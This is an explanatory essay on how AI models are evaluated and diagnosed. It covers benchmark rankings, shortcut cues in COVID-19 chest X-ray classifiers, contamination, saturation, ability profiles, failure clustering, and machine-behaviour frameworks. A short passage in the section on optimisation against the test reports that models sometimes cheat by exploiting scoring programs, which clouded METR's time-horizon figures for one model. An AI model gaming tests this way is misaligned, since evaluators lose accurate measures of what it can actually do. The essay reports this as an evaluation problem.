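# Understanding AI models beyond benchmark scores

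## What does a benchmark score show, and what does it leave out?

Researchers and companies judge AI models mainly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. A benchmark score shows how often a model succeeds, but not why it got one item right and the next one wrong, and the people who built the model often can't explain this either. In 2025 and 2026, several groups proposed organised research into such explanations, with diagnostic measurements, methods for examining a single model in depth, and shared catalogues of results. *The Case for Model Science* (Biecek, Longo and colleagues, 2026) states the complaint behind these proposals, which is that benchmarks reveal "whether models perform but not why they succeed or fail". The complaint is largely right, but it understates what benchmarks have done for the field.

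### Models, benchmarks and items

A trained model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which are learned from data. A large language model, which produces text, has billions of them. To process an input, such as a question or an X-ray image, a model combines it with the weights in many successive steps. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations, and they change with every input while the weights stay the same. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data, which changes the weights and so in effect makes a second model.

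An evaluation harness is the software that presents test items to a model and marks its answers. It also sets details people might not think of as part of the test, such as the wording of the instructions, the number of attempts, and the rule for picking the answer out of a long reply. On many benchmarks, it then averages the marks. If there are N items and item i earns a mark sᵢ of 1 or 0, the accuracy is (s₁ + … + s_N)/N. The marks and answers before averaging are called item-level data.

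An average score discards a lot of information, as a hypothetical test of ten questions about medicines shows. The first five questions ask for a dose printed on a label, and the last five also require converting units.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| Model B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 70% |

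Model A reads every label correctly but fails three of the five conversions. Model B makes mistakes of both kinds. A pharmacy that only needs labels read should prefer A, but it can't tell this from the average score. It can tell from the item-level results, though these don't show why A fails at conversions. A may multiply badly or confuse micrograms with milligrams. These faults need different repairs and would cause problems in different situations outside the test.

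Published evaluations seldom go even this far. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, read 200 papers from leading conferences on language processing and computer vision. Most of the metrics commonly used in these papers treat different errors alike. Accuracy, for instance, gives a missed disease and a false alarm the same weight. The papers typically included no error analysis or examples of what the model did.

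### The case for benchmarks

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts nearly every criticism of benchmarks but still defends them in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that shares its title with his book (2025). He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Under statistical theory, test data should be locked away, because people who repeatedly see their test results end up fitting their models to the test. Practitioners put the data on the internet instead. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, nevertheless supported real improvement in image recognition for nearly a decade. Anyone could train on the same images and compare results with everyone else, and more than 15,000 papers used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, in a similar way.

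Researchers have tested whether that decade of work only fitted models to quirks of two datasets. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) reports that when researchers recreated the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the models' accuracies changed but their ranking did not. *ImageNot* (2024) describes a harder test, using a dataset of the same name made up of noisy web images. The dataset is similar to ImageNet in size but as different as possible otherwise. When the researchers trained the main network designs of the ImageNet years from scratch on this data, the designs ranked in the same order as before. Hardt concludes that the scientific value of benchmarks lies in the rankings, not the scores themselves.

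This is good evidence that a network design, together with a way of training it, can keep its place in the ranking. Training from scratch produces new weights, so no individual trained model appeared in both rankings. Hutchinson and colleagues distinguish evaluations that judge a learning method from those that judge whether a given model suits a given use. The ImageNot result strongly supports using benchmarks for the first purpose, but it is of little help to a hospital about to install one fixed set of weights.

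The stability also doesn't carry over easily to language models. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* notes that rankings hold steady only among models with the same training data. Today's models learn from huge and mostly undisclosed collections of web text, so a weaker model may come out ahead because it was trained on more material like the test. Hardt proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them. When a benchmark merges many tasks into one ranking, adding weak models to the comparison can also reverse the order of the leading ones.

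Some rankings also draw finer distinctions than the data support. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, compared 39 models. On question answering, 16 of them were statistically indistinguishable from the best, and only 5.3% of adjacent pairs in the ranking had non-overlapping confidence intervals. On summarisation, one model led clearly, but the rankings alone would not show this difference between the two tasks.

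### Shortcuts: the chest X-ray study

A shortcut is a cue that gives right answers on the test data for a reason that will not hold elsewhere. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups reported models that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, had reason to doubt these results because of how the groups had assembled their data. The COVID-positive images came from one source and the negative images from another, so any systematic difference between the sources, even the style of lettering on the film, separated the positive images from the negative ones. A model could score well by recognising where an image came from. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2021.

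The team first had to train the models it wanted to examine, because papers usually gave directions for training a model but didn't include the trained model. Chance in training means that the same directions can produce a range of models, as DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. He and his colleagues built a representative model, varied it, and eventually audited hundreds. The main one was a DenseNet-121, a standard image-recognition network.

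The team trained models on two datasets. Dataset I, built according to common practice, combined 112,120 COVID-negative X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health with 408 images, 312 of them positive, that a public repository had gathered from journal figures and websites. Dataset II was fairer, with 96,270 negative and 1,596 positive images, all from the region of Valencia in Spain. The team tested each model on held-out images from its own dataset and on images from the other one.

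The measure was the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive image a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing yields 0.5 and perfect separation yields 1. DeGrave and colleagues report these averages:

| Training data | AUC on held-out images, same dataset | AUC on the other dataset |
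|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 |

They describe the first drop as a loss of half the performance. That is fair if performance is measured from 0.5, since the margin over guessing shrank from 0.49 to 0.26. The university's Allen School (2021) wrote in an account for general readers that accuracy fell by half, which the figures do not support. The second row is perhaps more worrying, because Dataset II had seemed the cleaner of the two.

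The team tested several other possible causes of the drop. Simpler networks did no better on the other dataset. "Positive" might also have meant different things in the two collections, because images from journal articles probably show visible disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. But the gap remained, at 0.973 against 0.74, when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

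To find the cues, the team drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels with the most influence on the output. Their method gradually blends a reference image into the image under study, records how sensitive the output is to each pixel along the way, and averages the results over many references. The maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they often marked the letters that show left and right on an X-ray, the image corners, or the diaphragm. The team also trained a generative adversarial network to redraw negative images as positive ones and positive images as negative ones. It changed the lungs, but it also added and removed letters and altered the image borders. The classifiers mostly assigned the redrawn images to the opposite class from the originals, and the AUC fell from above 0.99 to between 0.11 and 0.14.

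Saliency maps and redrawn images suggest possible causes of a model's predictions, which DeGrave and colleagues tested by editing X-rays by hand. When they swapped the left–right letters between a positive and a negative image, the model's confidence that the negative image showed COVID-19, measured in log odds, rose from −13.86 to −0.01. Changing only the lettering thus raised the estimated probability from about one in a million to about one in two. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and the published p-value implies that only four of these had a larger effect. Copying the shoulders of a negative image into its top corners, where shoulders tend to appear in the positive images, raised the log odds by about 6.5.

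The researchers edited a handful of images, chosen where the saliency maps had marked the lettering or the shoulders. Where a map had left the lettering unmarked, swapping it made no significant difference. The experiment therefore proves that such cues can dominate a decision, but it doesn't measure how often they do. The paper's conclusion that only a minority of the performance came from signs of disease is an inference. Half of the performance vanished on new data, and part of the remaining half may also have relied on shortcuts. Networks could tell a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam on either dataset with AUCs of at least 0.949, so some shortcuts could work on both. If men and women differ in infection rates at both hospitals, a model can exploit the difference at both, and an external test will not expose it. Biecek and colleagues, who use this study as a leading example,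 describe the artefacts as things like medical devices, although the edits were to lettering and shoulders.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, published in 2018, tested a model trained on pooled images from two hospital systems. The model reached an AUC of 0.931 on images from those systems and 0.815 on images from a third. A trivial rule that ranked patients only by how common pneumonia was in their hospital system reached 0.861 on the pooled test. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a follow-up from 2023, searched four COVID-19 image collections for telltale differences in sharpness and contrast. It found them in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, but in none of the three collections that medical professionals had curated, so shortcuts of this kind can be avoided.

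These models seem to have done little harm in hospitals. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use was probably rare or nonexistent, although several hospitals had installed at least one of them, COVID-Net, for unclear purposes.

### Contamination and faulty items

Contamination occurs when test items, or close copies of them, are in the training data. The model can then reproduce answers from that data, and the score overstates how well it would do on new problems. A faulty item is one that is scored incorrectly, for example because the answer key contains an error.

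SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, had both contamination and faulty tests. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that the benchmark was no longer useful as a measure of coding ability. Its audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Of the 138 problems it examined because models often failed them, at least 59.4% (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. Contamination raises a model's score, while faulty tests lower it when the model solves a problem in its own way. There is no reason to expect these effects to cancel out, and a model that remembers the published solution may also pass the faulty tests.

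*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) studies benchmarks in which AI agents try to make programs run faster. It examines whether the reference solutions still count as improvements on a different computer, and whether a few tasks with a large influence on the total score determine the ranking.

### Saturation, harnesses and optimisation against the test

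A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. This can now happen quickly. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark run by the research institute Epoch AI, opened in July 2025 with a best score of about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

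The two figures come from different versions of the test. The first is from the original 50 problems, and the second is from a set of 43 that Epoch published in June 2026 after correcting errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections can hardly account for the rise. Even if Tier 4 had the same share of errors and every error made its problem impossible to answer, a perfect mathematician would still have scored about 58% on the original set, far above 5%. The improvement is therefore real, though nobody can state its exact size. The score doesn't show what changed inside the models to produce it.

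One response to saturation is to keep collecting harder items as models improve. Hardt's group analysed these dynamic benchmarks and proved that progress on them can stall after a few rounds, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

Whether a benchmark is saturated can also depend on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, published two results for GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every provider, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model retains over a long run. The lower score is the right one for comparing Astra with its rivals, while the higher one may be closer to what a customer with OpenAI's tools would get.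 The gap suggests that many failures under the Standard harness may have come from losing track of earlier steps rather than from an inability to solve the puzzles. Testing that would require records of the individual runs. Meta's LLaMA 65B also once had conflicting published scores.

Optimisation against the test is the hardest problem to fix, because it follows from taking the test seriously. Biecek and colleagues cite Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". If developers keep whichever version of a model scores best, they select for everything that raises the score, including habits with no value outside the test. Training a model directly on a scoring program's output strengthens the effect. Biecek and colleagues describe the result as a treadmill, in which the field introduces a benchmark, optimises against it, retires it, and loses most of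 what it learned about scoring well on it. If they mean benchmark research in general, they overstate the loss, since the network designs that performed best on ImageNet also performed best on ImageNot. Their criticism applies better to knowledge about particular models, because competition for the next high score gives researchers little reason to gather it.

Models now sometimes pass a test by cheating, for instance by exploiting the scoring program. Evaluators then have to decide whether to count the pass as a success, count it as a failure, or exclude it. That choice depends on what the score is for, and readers who see only a single published score can't tell that anyone made it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by the time a skilled person would need.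 In June 2026 METR gave three different horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the result depended on how it counted cheating, and it did not regard the figures as robust.

### Describing, predicting and explaining

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that a score by itself measures performance relative to one dataset, and that any wider conclusion needs further assumptions. For the X-ray models, an AUC of 0.992 correctly described performance on held-out images from Dataset I, but it was badly wrong as a prediction for a hospital in Valencia, because that prediction depended on the new images resembling the old ones in every respect that affected the model's output.

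It is possible to predict a model's performance without knowing what causes it. For example, a hospital that tests a model on a thousand of its own recent X-rays can forecast next month's error rate fairly well, as long as the mix of patients and the equipment stay the same. Ability profiles, which rate a model on several abilities instead of giving it a single score, are meant to extend such forecasts to tasks that nobody has tested yet.

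An explanation identifies what in the input or the model produces the output, and it has to hold up when someone changes the supposed cause and observes the result. The letter swap was an experiment of this kind. A third hospital cannot use it to calculate the model's error rate there, but can learn from it to check the lettering on its films, and that new labelling equipment could change the model's diagnoses even if the patients stay the same.

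## Can better measurement explain why a model fails?

Some researchers think tests can explain a model's failures without anyone looking inside it. They argue that benchmarks should measure abilities instead of counting successes. If we could measure how much of each ability a model has and how much a task requires, we could explain a failure by identifying which ability the model had too little of. Psychologists have explained human performance with traits of this kind for over a century. The most developed attempt to do the same for AI is *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, which *Nature* published in April 2026, about a year after the preprint.

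### Item response theory

Item response theory is the usual mathematical form of the idea. It comes from human testing and puts test-takers and questions on one scale. A common version gives the probability of a correct answer as

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The item's discrimination, a, sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. When θ equals b, the chance is one half.

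Suppose a = 1 and θ = 1. The test-taker solves an item of difficulty 0 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), about 73%, and an item of difficulty 2 with probability 1/(1 + exp(1)), about 27%. With a = 2, the probabilities are 88% and 12%, so items with a higher a separate strong from weak test-takers more clearly. Another version adds a floor c for lucky guesses, P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))). On a question with four options, c might be 0.25, which raises the 27% to 45%.

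Nobody observes abilities or difficulties directly, so a program estimates both from a table of which test-takers solved which items. In the supplement to their paper, Zhou and colleagues explain that this works less well for AI than for people because the estimates depend on who took the test. Human populations are fairly stable, but new models replace old ones every few months. They mention two studies, released a few months apart, that used a related method, factor analysis, to extract underlying abilities from many models' scores. One study found three abilities and the other found one. An item also has no estimated difficulty until several models have tried it, so the basic theory can't predict success on a new question.

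The number b measures how hard an item is but not what makes it hard, which is a more serious gap for explaining why a model fails.

### Rating what a task demands

Zhou and colleagues fill this gap by rating the questions themselves. They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing levels of demand from 0 to 5+ on one scale, with three example questions per level. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, attention, and understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover features that make a question harder without requiring more skill. One is atypicality, meaning how unusual the question is, since a model may have memorised a common one. The other is volume, since ten additions in one question take no more arithmetic skill than one addition but leave more room for mistakes. A nineteenth rating, unguessability, runs from 0 to 100 and is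 low for multiple-choice questions.

In the Sally–Anne test, for example, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to realize that Sally will look where she left it. The question might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The team wanted a level to mean the same on every scale, so as a rule of thumb, roughly one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question of level l, or one in a thousand at level 4. They set the levels by judgement and left calibration on real people to future work.

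OpenAI's GPT-4o then used the rubrics to produce 289,944 ratings of 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people checked samples of 50 items per scale. GPT-4o's agreement with the human consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and above 0.7 counts as good. Replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, lowered the average only to 0.83. The ratings are therefore fairly reproducible, though all five checkers were authors of the paper.

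The team also filtered the data heavily. They started with 21,996 items and dropped any that GPT-4o flagged as ambiguous, subjective or labeled with the wrong answer, or on which two AI graders disagreed. Real users' questions aren't filtered this way, so the method may do worse on them.

### From ratings to an ability profile

Zhou and colleagues run a model on all the items, then measure its ability on one scale at a time. At each level of that scale, they keep only the items whose demands on the other scales are no higher. This prevents a question that is hard mainly because of its chemistry from counting as evidence about logic. They calculate the share of these items that the model solves at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve, like the one in item response theory. The model's ability on that scale is the area under the curve, which usually equals the level at which the model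 succeeds half the time. They repeat this for all 18 scales to get the model's ability profile.

The calculation uses only one model's results, so adding or removing other models doesn't affect it. The ability should also stay the same when the mix of easy and hard questions changes. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct solved 62% of the 3,785 items that qualified for the natural-science scale, and its ability was 4.3. Copying the 699 hardest of these items 500 times would lower its accuracy to below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability, would be the same.

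Ability profiles can explain scores that seem to conflict. A 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, though both benchmarks are supposed to test mathematical reasoning. The model's abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning are between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K item requires levels of 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, while the hard olympiad items require about 4 and sometimes 5. The profile therefore shows how much reasoning the model can manage, which is more useful than arguing from two percentages about whether it "can reason".

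The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, all from before spring 2025. Larger models had higher knowledge abilities. Models trained to work through a problem at length before answering were better at logical and quantitative reasoning and, more surprisingly, at reasoning about minds.

Some ability scores for the strongest models are partly guesswork. The scales stop at 5+ and the battery has few good items at that level, so scores above 5 come from extending the fitted curve. To fit the curve, the team assumes zero success at an imaginary level 20, and this one point carries half the total weight. Today's leading models are much stronger than any of the 15 models in the study, so measuring them would require harder items and more levels.

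### Predicting success on new items

If the ratings capture what makes questions hard, they should predict which new questions a model will get wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested this by training an assessor for each of the 15 models. An assessor is a separate program that estimates a model's chance of success on a question before the model answers it. Each assessor is a random forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees. It takes a question's 19 ratings as input and learns from the model's past successes and failures.

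The AUC is the probability that the assessor predicts a higher chance of success for a solved item than for a failed one. The table shows averages over the 15 models, weighted by their accuracy. The team withheld whole tasks from training for the "new tasks" results and whole benchmarks for the "new benchmarks" results.

| Input to the assessor | New items, familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
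|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One overall difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The benchmark's average accuracy would score 0.5 because it gives every item the same chance of success. The team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model to predict success from the question's text. It matched the full set of ratings on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new ones. It needed about 300 hours on a graphics processor, while the random forest needed four seconds on a laptop chip. The forest's probabilities differed from the actual success rates by an average of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks.

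These results are good for prediction, but they support the explanation less than the paper suggests. On new benchmarks, where a general account of abilities would be most useful, asking GPT-4o to rate a question's difficulty from 1 to 5 achieves 0.70, only 0.05 below the full set of ratings. Six ratings predict almost as well as 19. Much of the predictive power on familiar tasks also comes from features such as multiple-choice format, which have little to do with ability. On items that mainly demanded spatial and physical reasoning, failures were not more common when that demand was higher.

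The main assessor also does not use the ability profile. It learns directly from ratings and past results, so its success is evidence for the ratings and only indirectly for the profile. A formula in the supplement is a fairer test of the profile, and it compares abilities with demands without further training. For each scale, it calculates 1/(1 + exp(−(ability − demand))), then averages the results together with a term for guessing.

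The choice of average can change whether a model is predicted to succeed. In an example from the preprint by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict failure because the second ability falls short by 2. Ignoring guessing, the formula gives success probabilities of 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88 for the four scales. Their ordinary average is 0.67, which predicts success. Their geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, is 0.52, close to a coin toss. Only a rule that uses the lowest of the four clearly predicts failure. The explanation therefore depends on how far a surplus in one ability can make up for a shortage in another, which the profile doesn't show. The best average the team tried lies between the ordinary and the geometric mean. It reached an AUC of 0.76 on the battery, and its probabilities were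 off by about 11 percentage points.

### Construct validity

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. Zhou and colleagues used their ratings to check this for the 20 benchmarks, applying two conditions. First, a benchmark's items should vary widely in their demand for the intended ability, with a mean level of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1. Second, the mean demand for every other ability should be below 2.

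No benchmark met both conditions. According to the paper's listing, only five of the 20 met the first for even one ability they are meant to measure. MedCalcBench is meant to test medical calculation, but the only demand that varied enough was for attention, because the model has to find the relevant details in a patient's notes. A civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning varied mainly in the knowledge it required. A model that fails such an item may reason well but not know a fact, so calling the score a reasoning score gives the wrong explanation of the failure.

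The verdict is harsher than the evidence supports because it depends on the thresholds. A benchmark made up entirely of very hard logic puzzles would fail the first condition because its demands hardly vary, but a low score on it could still be a sign of weak logic. The team also translated each benchmark's claims into their own scales, and people could disagree about what a broader claim such as "reasoning" should include.

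The same question applies to the new scales. High agreement between people and GPT-4o shows that they apply the rubrics similarly, but not that a model uses an understanding of minds to solve items rated high on that scale. Models that reason at length may do well on these items by working them out like logic puzzles. Testing this would require items that demand a lot of understanding of minds and little logical reasoning, or the reverse.

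### Grouping items by which models fail them

Another approach starts with the failures and names the abilities later. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026), a June preprint, groups test items by which models get them wrong. If the same models fail a coding task and a history question, the two may have something in common that isn't apparent from their subjects. Saban is affiliated with the University of California, Berkeley, and with Patronus AI, which sells evaluation tools and so has an interest in such methods.

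The study covered 18 models and 2,664 single-turn tasks from six benchmarks. Saban kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four leading models failed, and represented each by its pattern of passes and failures, with a small weight for its text. A clustering program sorted the tasks into 25 groups, most of which contained tasks from more than one benchmark. GPT-5.4 then read five typical tasks from each group and gave the group a name.

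The groups are meant to reveal a new model's weaknesses quickly. To test this, Saban left out one model at a time, built the groups from the other 17, and used a small sample of tasks to estimate how the groups ranked from the omitted model's weakest to its strongest. Saban then compared this ranking with the one from all the data, using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. With 50 tasks spread across the groups, τ was 0.81, compared with 0.34 for 50 random tasks. Ignoring ties, about 90% of pairs were in the right order with the spread-out tasks and 67% with the random ones.

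Random selection is a weak baseline, though. Spreading the 50 tasks evenly over the six benchmarks gave 0.64, and picking the tasks with the most uncertain outcomes gave 0.66. FailureScope's advantage was gone at 100 tasks, and at 500 the uncertainty method reached 1.00 while FailureScope stayed at 0.82. The score also favours FailureScope, because it ranks weaknesses by the same groups that FailureScope samples from. FailureScope looks useful when tests are so expensive that only a few dozen can be run.

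The groups are also based on limited data. Twelve of the models had no results on three of the benchmarks, which left 55.2% of the pass-or-fail entries empty, and Saban filled them with each model's average. The paper also classifies 836 of the 1,253 tasks as universal failures. When every model fails a task, the results don't show whether the models lack an ability or the answer key is wrong.

Even with complete data, a group would show only that certain failures occur together. That is a reason to look for a common cause, and GPT-5.4's label for the group is a guess at that cause. The groups may also change when new models are added, and Zhou and colleagues set out to avoid this kind of dependence on the population of models.

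Both methods need item-level data, which few evaluations publish, though projects such as OpenEval try to supply it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe *MADE*, a Huawei system that uses several AI agents to search such data and write diagnostic reports. In one example, average accuracy rose by 0.36 percentage points between two releases of a model, which concealed that the newer release had fixed 67 failures and introduced 65 new ones. Human experts preferred MADE's reports to those of rival systems in 87.9% of comparisons, but they were judging the reports' quality, and a convincing report can still name the wrong cause.

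### Abilities and internal causes

Zhou and colleagues describe their explanations as causal. For example, they calculate from the DeepSeek model's profile that its GSM8K score would barely change if its quantitative ability fell from 4.5 to 3, but would drop sharply if it fell to 1. To test this as a causal claim, someone would have to weaken only the model's quantitative reasoning and then run GSM8K again. DeGrave and colleagues did this kind of test when they swapped the letters on chest X-rays, because the letters were the supposed cause.

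An ability summarizes a model's successes and failures on many questions, so a lack of ability can help explain a failure on a different question, even though that explanation can sound circular. If the model fails a new question that demands a lot of logic, its profile connects that failure to a wider pattern and predicts others. But the profile doesn't identify the process that went wrong. Model A in the medicines test might receive the same low rating for quantitative reasoning whether it multiplied badly or mixed up its units.

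The rubrics also describe what it takes to solve a question properly. If a model uses a shortcut instead, its success still counts towards an ability it may not have. The atypicality scale is meant to catch memorised questions, but GPT-4o rates it from the question's text without seeing the model's training data. A rubric for reading chest X-rays would have had the same problem with the COVID-19 models.

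The demands of a question can't explain some failures. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that two very similar wordings of a question can produce different answers, even though both would typically receive the same demand ratings. They also found items that GPT-4o failed even though both people and GPT-4o rated them fairly easy on the leading scale. They suggest that other demands of those items came close to the model's limits. That is possible, but the same explanation could excuse any failure on an easy item.

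Many decisions don't require knowing the internal cause of a failure. The pharmacy that only needs a model to read labels can choose one without knowing why the other misreads them. A company with several models can send each question to the one most likely to answer it correctly, or to a person when every model's predicted chance of success is low. A benchmark designer can remove items that require abilities the benchmark isn't meant to measure. Employers and schools often make similar decisions about people without knowing what happens in their brains.

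This reply is right for decisions about where to use a model, as long as the new questions resemble those already tested. On unfamiliar benchmarks, an AUC of 0.75 means that when the assessor compares a question the model solves with one it fails, it rates the failed question higher about a quarter of the time. That may be acceptable for saving money on easy queries, but it is a weak safeguard where a single error could injure someone. The reply works less well for repairing a model. A developer who learns that logical reasoning is the weak point knows which kind of training data to try, but not whether the model lacks a step, has the step but fails to use it, or loses the result halfway through. These possibilities differ in the model's activations, so a researcher has to examine or alter the computation itself to tell them apart.

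## Which disciplines have been proposed for studying trained models?

Several groups now want to study AI models the way scientists have long studied things they didn't build. Each group has borrowed questions and standards of evidence from animal behaviour, cognitive science or medicine. Model Science tries to bring these groups together.

### Machine behaviour

*Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, *Nature*, 2019) proposed studying AI systems as biologists study animals. According to Quanta Magazine's *Iyad Rahwan Is the Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the idea began when Rahwan wondered why only computer scientists were studying AI algorithms. These systems are mostly studied by the people who build them, who mainly check whether a system does its intended job. Few have training in experimental design, sampling or causal inference. Behavioural scientists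 have this training but often can't judge the technology.

The proposed field covers single machines, groups of machines, and groups that mix machines and people. Its evidence comes from randomised experiments, observational studies and population statistics. Researchers can compare one machine across several conditions or several machines under the same condition. The letter swap on the chest X-rays compared one machine across conditions, although DeGrave and colleagues didn't describe it in these terms.

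The field's questions come from Nikolaas Tinbergen, a biologist who shared a Nobel Prize for founding the study of animal behaviour. He asked what mechanism produces a behaviour, how it develops during an animal's life, what function it serves in survival and reproduction, and how it evolved. To explain a bird's song fully, for example, we need to know both how the bird learned it and how its species came to sing it.

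Rahwan and colleagues mostly discuss trading programs, driverless cars and news feeds, but their questions also apply to language models. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a behaviour they could be used to study, which McCoy and colleagues documented in 2024. When OpenAI's GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% if the answer was 29.

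To find the mechanism, we would have to know what happens inside GPT-4 between reading the list and answering. It might estimate the length roughly and then output a common number close to that estimate, or it might count correctly and lose the result while producing the answer. The accuracy figures fit both possibilities, and outsiders can't inspect GPT-4's activations to tell which is right.

How the behaviour developed is easier to explain. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to predict the next piece of text, and Ku and colleagues presume that 30 appears more often than 29 in ordinary writing. Researchers could test this explanation by changing how often the two numbers appear in the text used to train small models.

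A machine's function is whatever leads people to buy, keep or copy it. A model's tendency to produce likely text probably helps with most of the work customers want done, and few customers need it to count letters. If so, developers had little commercial reason to remove the fault. Evidence for this would have to come from developers' decisions and customers' choices, since the model's weights don't record either.

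The evolutionary answer is that GPT-4 inherited next-word prediction from earlier language models. Developers reuse network designs, data and training methods, so old choices still affect new systems. McCoy and colleagues found a similar preference for likely answers in a range of language models. This is consistent with common inheritance, but each model could also have acquired the preference separately during training.

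Distinguishing these questions is useful because an answer to one can easily be mistaken for an answer to another. For example, we can know that a model learned an error from its training data without knowing which computation produces it. The comparison with animals is weaker for function and evolution, as Rahwan and colleagues partly acknowledge. Animals have no designer, and a mutation can't spread to millions of animals overnight the way a software update can spread to cars. A developer who wants to repair one model will mostly need to know about its mechanism and development.

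Machine behaviour now has a dedicated research centre, the Center for Humans and Machines in Berlin, which Rahwan directs. *Concept 1*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's description of the centre's research, lists cooperation between people and machines, moral hazards, and AI's effect on culture among the fundamental questions. Studying these questions rarely requires a detailed account of how one trained model works.

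### Marr's three levels

Cognitive scientists have spent about 70 years trying to understand minds largely from the outside. Ku and colleagues argue that their methods suit language models, especially those whose weights companies keep secret. They organise these methods by the three levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982. The computational level describes what problem a system solves and what the ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level describes the procedure and representations the system uses, and the implementation level describes their physical form.

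A cash register illustrates the difference. At the computational level, it adds prices, which explains why the order of the items doesn't change the total. At the algorithmic level, it might add digits from right to left and carry. At the implementation level, it uses gears or transistors. Two registers can do the same addition by different procedures, or follow the same procedure with different parts.

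For a language model, the training objective is a good starting point at the computational level because people wrote it down. McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter. Bayes' rule shows why:

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well the question fits the answer, and the second measures how common the answer is. If a model counted perfectly, a list of 29 letters would have no chance of fitting the answer 30, so it wouldn't matter how common 30 is. But suppose the model's count is imprecise, so that the list fits 29 only twice as well as 30, and 30 is five times as common in text. The odds are then 5 to 2 in favour of 30, and the model gives the wrong answer a probability of about 71%.

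The same reasoning predicts errors on other tasks. GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. This approach can find weaknesses that ability profiles miss. The rubrics of Zhou and colleagues would presumably give nearly the same ratings to counting 29 letters and counting 30, because both tasks require the same skills. McCoy and colleagues found the difference by asking what would be hard for a text predictor instead of what is hard for people.

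Their explanation applies to all models trained this way, so it doesn't show why one makes more of these errors than another. The percentages also come from a model released in 2023. Many newer models write out intermediate steps before answering, which could reduce the effect.

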